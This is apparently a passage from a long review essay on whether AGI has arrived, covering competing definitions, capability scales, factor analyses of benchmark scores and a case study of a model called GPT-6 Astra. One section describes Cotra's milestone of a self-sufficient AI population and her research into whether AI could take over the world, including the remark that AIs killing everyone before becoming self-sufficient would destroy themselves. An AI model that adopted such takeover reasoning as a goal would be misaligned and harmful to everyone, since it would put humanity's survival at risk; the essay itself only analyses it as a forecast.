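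2. We judge that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should accept the same evidence from machines.
4. Today's language models provide at least as much of it as we ask of a person.
5. So today's language models have general intelligence.

They sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers, which Johnson describes in the university's account of the article. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test, where a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 trial, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real humans. The second tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The four say models had reached both tiers. The third is revolutionary discovery,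 which they don't require because few humans achieve it.

But the same evidence can support different conclusions about a person and a machine, because one strong ability is a much poorer guide to the others in a model than in a person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that people arguing about AI have largely ignored the research on human tests, which already has a definition of general intelligence. The third premise is fair about the kind of evidence but not the amount, because with a machine we have to check abilities that we'd take for granted in a person.

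In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly argue that a high benchmark score may not carry over to slightly different work, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers increasingly train models on the tests or on closely similar data. They also accuse the four of redefining AGI, which used to mean flexible competence across many environments, including new ones.

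Some of their evidence is weaker than this. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But how much firms gain from AI depends on cost, habit and regulation as well as on what it can do. They also argue that behaviour is a poor guide, because different processes can produce the same output. In one study they cite, people and language models often agreed on whether a news source was reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. This is still a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by testing for it. It is a good reason for broader tests, but it doesn't show that we need to examine the processes behind the behaviour. The definition from Legg and Hutter that the three appeal to doesn't mention inner processes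 either.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest asking whether any given criticism is "prescriptive" or "empirical". A prescriptive critic requires a system to work in a certain way, however well it performs. An empirical critic predicts that a system with a particular design won't be able to do something, and has to concede the point if it does. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) falls between the two. It holds that rising scores don't show that models meet the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover all of those requirements. If someone turned each requirement into a test, the criticism would be empirical.

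In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no explanation of it that leaves intelligence out. But Vannacci argues that we do know how language models work: engineers optimise them to predict tokens, and this is enough to explain what they do.

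It's hard to see how any machine could meet this standard. Everything a computer does follows from its program, data and inputs, so its mechanism would account for its behaviour even if it outdid every human at everything. By the same standard, a complete neuroscience would seem to remove the grounds for calling people intelligent. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict tokens also explains rather little. In Johnson's account, Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful".

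The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In principle, a gigantic look-up table could hold a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so intelligence can't just be a matter of output. When we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation, and we should use everything we know. A quick glance is enough to tell that something in a grocery shop is fruit, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Likewise, when we judge what a system's text shows, we should consider that engineers built the system to produce humanlike text.

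Maudlin is right that the example refutes a purely behavioural definition. He admits that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says this doesn't affect the conceptual point. The size does matter in practice, though. Two people could agree with him about the table, expect the same work from a model next year and disagree only about whether to call that work intelligent. That disagreement would matter for purposes such as understanding minds, but not for predicting what the model can do.

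Other philosophers on Daily Nous found gaps in the reasoning. Daniel Story noticed that the four start from a common definition that compares AGI with humans, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later reject the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. The four answer that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it accurately answered whatever it was asked, even if it never started anything itself. That may be so, but Conner's question was about *general* intelligence, and an oracle that can't take on a project lacks something that most people have. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the same week, argues that the problem is more with the question than the answer, because human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities and AI can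 have it in one sense and lack it in another.

### A list from 2018

Later that month *AGI is Here*, a post on LessWrong, tried to avoid arguing about today's definitions. After about two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, its author asked himself what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2 came out. His list has four items:

- It can think, and reason in novel ways.
- It can plan, including actions that nobody has envisioned before.
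- It can achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it sets for itself.
- It is flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks that a human can.

He considers it hard to deny that the two models met the first three. The fourth is debatable because the models couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, which he attributes to their harnesses (the software around them) and to the state of robotics. He concludes that we have a "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the name, though it lacks the continuous learning and robot body that many people had expected.

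He didn't write the list in 2018, which is an obvious weakness. It is what he would "probably" have said then, and someone impressed by a model will easily believe they had asked for the things it can do. The list is also lenient, since a system can attempt a task and fail. Commenters complained that he gave no examples for the first three items, and that the models are much less competent outside coding. He replied that he wasn't trying to argue rigorously and mostly wanted to convey how alarmed he was.

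Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by a definition the consultancy had already written in August 2025. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, and expects it to arrive in four stages. By this definition, Astra barely reaches the first stage, "competent", because it built its own tools and learned within a session, though it collaborates poorly. Writing the criteria first avoids the problem of hindsight, but the first stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which sounds a lot like narrow AI.

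In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd answers people who made the same claim about Claude Code and GPT-5.3. He takes from Morris and colleagues the idea that generality and capability are matters of degree, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is the natural one. He compares AI with skilled people, because employers don't hire at random. By this standard, he says, the models of early 2026 were superhuman at reading and recall and expert at coding tasks of several hours. Yet they were worse than almost anyone at managing projects that take more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also failed at simple web navigation, couldn't deal with scammers, couldn't beat children at Pokémon, and couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week.

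Todd also replies to the point about harnesses that some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw ability, and that even if a better harness would close them, nobody had built it yet. This is right if we are asking what exists today. But a harness can greatly improve a model's results. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone who says that a model is AGI and someone who says that no working system is AGI may therefore both be right, because a working system includes the harness as well as the model.

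A reader of Todd's objected that human ability is a poor yardstick. A mathematician does far better with a pencil than without one, and much better still with software such as Mathematica, so Todd would have to specify the tools and the time allowed. Todd uses the human level anyway because he thinks AI with a narrower range than ours will remain a tool that makes people more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything we can could act more like extra workers and do its own research.

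### A milestone that is harder to dilute

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. For example, she wrote, the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine. She thought AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that better prompts or harnesses wouldn't fully make up for it. But she didn't find the argument very interesting, because "AGI" is so easy to water down.

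She proposes a different milestone, a *completely self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house them. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and find new sources of energy as old ones ran short.

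Nobody could mistake a clever chatbot for a self-sufficient population of AIs. The milestone also bears directly on Cotra's research into whether AI could take over the world, since AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She bets that many people who say we already have AGI would consider this forecast "absolutely crazy", which suggests that sharing the label tells us little about what they expect.

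One drawback of the milestone is that it depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI could do. Capable systems might not reach it because they lack robots and humans still run the power stations. Cotra welcomes this dependence because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains quickly once they can. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI could replace the few remaining human workers. Another drawback is that the milestone doesn't measure generality in an individual system. A collection of specialist systems might reach it, and no human could build a chip factory alone. The milestone is best understood as a forecast about the world, and it doesn't settle how to describe current models.

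### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI exists often accuse those who disagree of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* made this charge in November 2025. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises him as saying that someone from 1995 might think today's AI superhuman, yet GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test "barely made the news". Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accuse enthusiasts of lowering the standard until existing products meet it.

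Some changes of standard are reasonable. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe reported that a student program of about 960 lines, with a word list, scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It looked for number patterns and missing letters and could do nothing else. Its scores didn't show that it was more intelligent than most people, because the tests measure intelligence only on the assumption that a human is taking them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who support the claim that AGI exists, accept the same point about professional exams.

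To show that a test never measured what people intended, a critic has to say what it missed and then find a system that passes the test but lacks the missing thing. This is easy with exams, because the critic can give a model that passed a law exam a day's legal work and see whether it can do it. It also helps if the critic says in advance which new result would change their mind. A critic whose only complaint is that a machine passed is being evasive. The Turing test had a known flaw long before GPT-4.5, since simpler chatbots had fooled judges by changing the subject. That objection to the test is therefore not new, though anyone who accepted the test until 2025 should explain why they now reject it.

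Cotra meets this standard by openly proposing a new milestone rather than pretending that AGI always meant a self-sufficient population. Forrester complains that Gary Marcus helped to write one definition and then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. That would be moving the goalposts unless Marcus can say what the first definition left out. But he hasn't dismissed every new model. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him calling Astra impressive and finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the world, which he had long argued AI would need. Goertzel has kept to one objection, that AI lacks creativity, but he states it so loosely that it's hard to tell what would meet it.

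### What they still disagree about without the word

If we bar the word "AGI", along with "general" and "intelligent", most of these people can still find something to argue about:

| Kind of difference | Question that remains | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | How well must a system do a wide range of tasks before we mark the occasion? | Sloan: well enough to be useful for almost anything. Todd: as well as skilled people |
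| Threshold | Does it matter how the system produces its answers? | The Nature essay: no. Vannacci and Maudlin: yes |
| Threshold | Must it act on its own initiative? | The Nature essay: no. Conner: perhaps |
| Fact | Can it learn on the job and keep what it learns? | Cotra and Todd: not in early 2026 |
| Fact | Can people rely on it over long tasks? | Quattrociocchi and colleagues and Todd: no |
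| Fact | Can it produce original ideas? | Goertzel: it lacks a creative spark |
| Consequences | Will systems like these soon replace researchers, or survive without us? | Cotra: more likely than not able to survive without us by 2036. Todd: about a 25% chance of automating AI research before 2029 |

How much ability a system needs to count as AGI is mostly a question of how people use the term, and no experiment can settle it. The factual questions do have answers, which have changed since several of the objections were made.

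Learning has changed the most. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra needed fewer actions than the median human in ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out unfamiliar games without instructions. Models therefore no longer always need far more experience than people to master something new, though their original training still uses far more text than anyone could read. The remaining gap is in retention. Forrester says that Astra's learning "dies with the run", while a person who works out a game one day is usually better at it the next. The benchmark also covers only part of what people want to know. An expert quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* says that it tests fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and the foundation that runs the benchmark says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

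The evidence on long tasks is less clear. In February 2026, one commenter on *AGI is Here* put the limit at tasks that take a human about twelve hours. By September, Forrester thought that Astra met a standard that includes carrying out related tasks over several days, but under close supervision. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that outside researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation and thought that opaque testing made it hard to tell how reliable it was. Todd's claim that models can't manage anything beyond a couple of days now looks too strong. It is still fair to ask whether someone could leave a model in charge of a bathroom renovation without checking on it, and this would cost little to test.

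Goertzel's view of AI's originality has hardly changed, although the models have. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* reported in 2025 that he found the model useful for formatting papers and parsing mathematics, but warned against mistaking it for true independent thinking. His remark in 2026 that Astra does only what he could do himself is difficult to generalise, because OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had attributed earlier proofs of that kind to fast search and recombination of known techniques, which may also describe a good deal of human mathematics. If originality means reaching results that experts had failed to reach, AI has it, at least in mathematics. If it means conceiving a new kind of question or method, we need a test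 for that, preferably one in which specialists judge human and machine work without knowing which is which.

Sloan and Todd disagree more about what to expect from AI than about today's models. Both think that today's systems are remarkably general but haven't transformed the world. Sloan wants to call them AGI so that people stop waiting for a utopia that is always said to be near. Todd worries that if these systems are called AGI, people will conclude that AGI is unimportant and won't be ready for systems that can do nearly everything a skilled person can. They could agree on every test result and still give opposite advice about the word, because Todd expects a larger change to come and Sloan suspects that the promise of one is mostly a sales pitch.

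## Attempts to measure general intelligence in AI systems

For AGI 1.0 to rank above AGI 0.5, we need a way to tell which of two systems is more generally capable. This is easy if one system is better at everything. But if one drafts better contracts and the other remembers clients better, we need a rule for weighing the two abilities. Several groups have proposed scales, and other researchers have asked whether AI systems' scores on different tests correlate strongly enough for a single number to summarize them.

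### Levels based on human percentiles

Morris and colleagues divide the performance side of their grid into six levels. They wanted something like the standard levels of driving automation, which let people discuss progress and policy without fixing on one finish line. Each level sets a minimum for performance. The examples here come from the 2024 revision:

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
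|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
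| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system earns a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their overall rating was therefore "Emerging AGI". (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives the rating as "Competent" narrow AI. This is wrong, but the mistake is understandable, because the original table also lists language models in that cell for the few tasks they did well.)

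Under this scheme, part of the dispute over whether AGI exists is about which level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at Level 1, many other definitions at about Level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Level 4. In 2023, one person could therefore say that AGI had arrived and another that it was three levels away, even if both accepted every rating in the table.

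A system's level depends heavily on what "most" means. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and only the 40th on the rest is a Virtuoso if "most" means more than half, but Emerging, three levels lower, if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues set no percentage and also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't include a benchmark, but it proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. A system could be given a rating once its remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice. Adding tasks would make it harder for developers to train a system just to pass the test. But an unchanged system could then drop a level because testers had added tasks it can't do. Anyone assigning version numbers on this basis would also have to say which edition of the test they had used.

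The levels rank systems but don't measure how far apart they are. Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, while the higher levels compare it with skilled ones. Percentiles also don't measure how much better one performance is than another. Going from the 90th to the 99th percentile might take a slight improvement in spelling but an enormous one in mathematical research.

A system can also be capable of more than people get out of it. Morris and colleagues judged that DALL-E 2 drew at the Expert level but might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best work. They therefore want tests that resemble ordinary use.

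### Grades of generality

The table has only two columns for generality, so AlphaGo, which plays one board game, counts as "narrow" along with any system that handles a whole group of related tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think that two columns are too crude for forecasting a system's effects. Above a zero grade for systems that can't do anything, their five grades are:

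- **G.1:** one task, such as the game of Go. They put AlphaGo here.
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving. Their example is a Waymo car.
- **G.3:** several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic.
- **G.4:** most domains of human cognitive work.
- **G.5:** all of them.

The criticism is fair because people use the table to classify systems, even though Morris and colleagues could reply that only the table is crude and that their definition of generality as a range of tasks already allows for degrees.

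The new grades are also too coarse in the range where people dispute whether a system is AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same generality grade, G.3, to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although the second could control a web browser and carry out much longer sequences of actions. They record those differences on separate scales for autonomy, effect on the environment and complexity of goals.

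To move from G.3 to G.4, a system must cover most domains, so its grade can depend on how domains are counted. A system that is good at law, medicine and accounting but bad at two other things would pass if those three count as separate domains, but not if they count as one domain of professional knowledge. The grades also require a system to "master" tasks or to "operate successfully" without specifying how well.

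### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which grew out of more than a century of statistical work on which mental test scores tend to go together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning beneath it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth ten points, divided among its narrow abilities. For example, under long-term memory storage, a system can earn four points for learning associations, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for recalling things exactly. In one sample question, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before.

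| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
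| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Memory storage was GPT-5's largest single loss, but it accounts for fewer than a quarter of the missing points. A perfect score for memory storage alone would have raised the model's total to 67. The ten-point loss understates how much this weakness mattered in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, but that comparison does not fit a score that adds the parts up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average for this reason, and its alternative cuts GPT-5's score to about 24%.

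Twelve of the 30 points in the rise from 27 to 57 came from images and sound: six for hearing, four for vision and two for the parts of working memory that use them. GPT-4 had scored zero on all of these. These abilities make a model more capable, but most people don't have them in mind when they say that a model has become more intelligent. A blind lawyer would lose ten points for vision alone, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

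The sample questions include calculus problems, the repetition of a rhythm and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, a score of 100 means mastery of everything on the list, so many well-educated adults would presumably score lower. The score is therefore better at showing where a system is weak than at showing when it becomes as general as a person. Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework could help because it would compare systems with a sample of adults. But its ten faculties differ from Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and one of them is social cognition. In the Hendrycks scheme, the explicit test of understanding other people's beliefs is worth two points out of 100, although general knowledge and vision cover other social skills. A system with poor social skills could therefore look nearly complete under that scheme but show an obvious weakness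 under Burnell and colleagues' framework.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available. This makes the score harder to game than a fixed set of questions would, but two graders may award different totals. They would have to agree, for example, on how to treat "capability contortions", the paper's term for using one strength to hide a weakness. A model that accepts very long prompts can reread a month of correspondence every morning, and one with a search engine can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues don't regard either as a substitute for memory, partly because rereading everything takes a lot of computation and becomes unworkable as material accumulates over weeks. An employer might accept either method if the system gets the facts right.

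Official scores for newer models would help, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. In a comment on an article he had written with Laura Hiscott, Adam Khoja, one of the group, said that the latest models had made him more confident of a score of at least 95. He put the probability at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the new framework puts us about halfway to AGI. Having half the points may not mean that half the work is done. GPT-5 gained six points over GPT-4 in mathematics and none in memory storage, so some points have clearly been easier to gain than others. Khoja and Hiscott recognise this by sorting the remaining gaps by the size of the advance needed: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a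 change on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. If they are wrong about even one of the abilities, the total score could reach the nineties and stay there for years.

### Is there a single factor?

The choice of weights would matter less if all the abilities rose and fell together. In people they partly do, and psychologists use *g*, the general factor, to summarise what a person's scores on different mental tests have in common. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on a set of tests.

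In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a similar factor in AI. He collected published scores for 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because old models were never run on the new benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on the old ones. His main analysis therefore covers the 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

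The method, principal component analysis, works roughly as follows:

1. Put every test on the same scale, by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated.
3. Find the weighted sum of the five tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first component, which Krakauer calls G.
4. Find the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are five.

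Each component has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how much variation it captures. The first component's share is

ρ₁ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄ + λ₅)

The eigenvalues for five standardised tests add up to five. The first was 4.50, so G accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than *g* does in people.

Much of this is because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two tests will look closely related if the sample includes both old and new models. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. He reports that an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found a share of about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They interpreted the common factor as achievement, meaning what a system has already learned, and found little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

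The "fall" in the title is a drop in the share of variation that G accounted for, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks this happened because developers, who had all been relying on bigger models and more data, began to specialise. This is plausible, but each figure is based on only seven models. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true one between about 0.46 and 0.99, so the drop could be due to chance.

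The decline could also be a result of test saturation. When most models score close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, which weakens the test's correlations with other tests. Krakauer notes that a saturated test is useless for this kind of analysis, but doesn't rule out saturation as a cause of the decline. After September 2024, a second factor seems to appear, separating models that reason at length from those that rely on recall. The evidence for it comes from only four models, too few for a significance test, and in the larger samples a comparison with randomly shuffled data supported only one factor.

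He also examines the correlations that remain after subtracting G. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the method makes a negative average almost inevitable. The five tests count nearly equally towards G, so after subtracting it, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. If *K* tests count equally and have equal leftover variation, the average leftover correlation is −1/(*K* − 1), or −0.25 for five tests. An average of −0.24 is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive (competition mathematics with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming) are more interesting, though a larger sample would have to confirm them.

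Missing scores forced Krakauer to drop 20 of his 39 models. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a way round this. It gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope, and fits them so that

expected score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two models that never took the same test can then go on one scale, as long as other models link the tests. The price is that the index treats every departure from the curve as error. If one model is better than its number suggests at programming and worse at reading charts, and another is the reverse, they can have the same index. A buyer who needs charts would want to know which is which.

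### Why correlated scores can hide a weak ability

Suppose that three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics, and 1, 2 and 3 in long-term memory. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and a single component captures 100% of the variation, yet even the best model can remember almost nothing. The component doesn't reflect this because the method first subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread, which removes all information about how high the scores are. A strong general factor means that a model ahead of others on one test is probably ahead on the rest, but it may still do badly on some of them.

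Comparing a person's score with the average rarely misleads us, because designers of intelligence tests set the scale by what ordinary people can do. Someone who scores well above average on most tests can usually cope with daily life. A language model that scores well above the average model may still lack basic abilities, since all language models might be very bad at the same thing.

Factor analysis misses any ability at which every model fails, because it relies on differences between models' scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing memories, and none of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests this ability. A factor study could therefore find near-perfect generality in a group of systems that cannot remember their users from one day to the next. Before giving a system a number meant to represent general intelligence, we would have to check its lowest scores directly.

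### The choice of tasks

Every one of these measures depends on someone's selection of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to show mathematically that this is unavoidable. He doesn't treat AGI as a property of a system alone, but writes it as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a set of possible tasks, μ is a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up, Π measures performance and B is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. He then lists nine conditions, or axioms. The most important is breadth. For a task τ drawn at random from μ,

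P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the system must reach the standard θ on all but a small share δ of the tasks it meets.

Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of short writing tasks but only 40% of month-long bookkeeping jobs, and δ is 10%. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of the work and writing the rest, the system succeeds about 96% of the time and passes. If bookkeeping makes up 20%, the same system succeeds about 87% of the time and fails. Majumdar's first theorem shows more generally that if a system performs better on some tasks than on others, one can choose a threshold and two task distributions so that it counts as AGI under one distribution but not the other.

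That result is correct and hardly depends on his other axioms. It applies to any definition that requires success on a given share of tasks. It doesn't apply to a definition that requires success on every task in a list, because the mix then makes no difference, although someone still has to write the list. It also doesn't apply to definitions that require consciousness or a particular inner mechanism.

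The other axioms are more debatable. Majumdar requires a system to adapt, transfer what it learns, combine skills, cope with small changes to a task, pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. He makes all nine axioms compulsory. The one about tools requires them to improve the system's average performance by a fixed amount, so taken literally it would exclude a system that was already perfect without them. In an appendix he argues that his results still hold under weaker conditions on adaptation, transfer and robustness. This seems right for the first theorem, which uses none of these conditions.

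His second result is that even a tiny change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's claim to be AGI, but this is true only when the system has barely passed. The proof makes a task that the system fails more common, and it works only if the task's new weight is greater than δ, the failure rate that the definition tolerates, which need not be tiny. Suppose that δ is 10% and the system fails 4% of the time. A change that moves less than 6% of the probability from some tasks to others can't raise the failure rate above 10%. This is a good reason to publish the margin as well as the verdict when measuring systems in practice.

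The theorem that universal robustness is impossible has a similar flaw. Its proof is valid only if the guarantee allows no failures at all, a standard that no person meets either. Majumdar assumes that a small alteration, such as rewording the question, harms performance on some tasks, and concludes that the guarantee fails. But the guarantee allows a share of failures, so it still holds if, for example, that share is 5% and rewording causes only 1%.

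In his last main result, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, from computer science, to argue that no program could correctly decide from code alone, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. He infers that an AI can't certify its own generality, and that plans for AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they rely on such a certificate. Even if he is right, evaluators can still do what they do now, which is run a particular system on a sample of tasks and estimate how often it fails. If it fails 40 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, its failure rate on that mix is about 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed limit on running time, they could in principle test every task. Developers could likewise use good estimates, without proof, to improve a system.

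Majumdar also calls forecasts of AGI category errors unless they specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. He is right that a date alone is ambiguous, but this is fairly easy to fix. Khoja's forecast names a score on a published scale, and people can bet on it. The choice of task mix also matters less as a system improves. Majumdar proves that the lowest average performance over all possible mixes equals the performance on the system's worst task. If that performance is good enough, the system's average is good enough under any mix.

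The weights in the ten-ability score play the same role as Majumdar's distribution. GPT-5 would score 100 if all the weight went to mathematics and zero if it all went to memory storage. Its score of 57 comes from the equal weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. People who disagree about how far apart the two models are could still agree on which should have the higher version number.

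## One model judged by many definitions: GPT-6 Astra

Judging one model by many definitions of AGI shows how much the verdict depends on the definition. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal in the field, did this for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had launched the model a week earlier with talk of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed that AGI had arrived. The Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed, going back to Alan Turing's in 1950.

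### Direct evidence, older evidence and no evidence

Some of these tests have results from Astra itself. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tried the model on its puzzle games, and OpenAI published scores in mathematics, programming and office work. For other tests, the only results come from older models. AGI Society's table lists "Prior GPT evidence" for the Imitation Game, Turing's own name for the Turing test. Some tests have no evidence of either kind. The coffee test is one, because Astra only operates software.

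A new model can usually do whatever mathematics its predecessors could, but it is less certain to match them at the Imitation Game. A company could train its next model always to admit that it is an AI, and that model would fail the game however capable it was.

The only evidence on the Lovelace Test is also older, but more evidence might not settle whether a model passes. A system passes if it can produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. Engineers can explain in general how training leads to a model that writes proofs, but they usually can't trace why it found a particular one. Hardly any machine could pass if the general explanation is enough, but most large language models already pass if the designers need the detailed one.

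We also have to separate Astra's results from those of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model is more capable than Astra, which formalized and checked the proof. The result is much stronger evidence that OpenAI has built AGI than that Astra is AGI.

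### What Astra scored

The main results, with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released two months earlier, are:

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks in ordinary desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
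| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes with many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), Wu Jiangfeng (2026) infers from these numbers that Astra comes close to human ability or exceeds it when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague.

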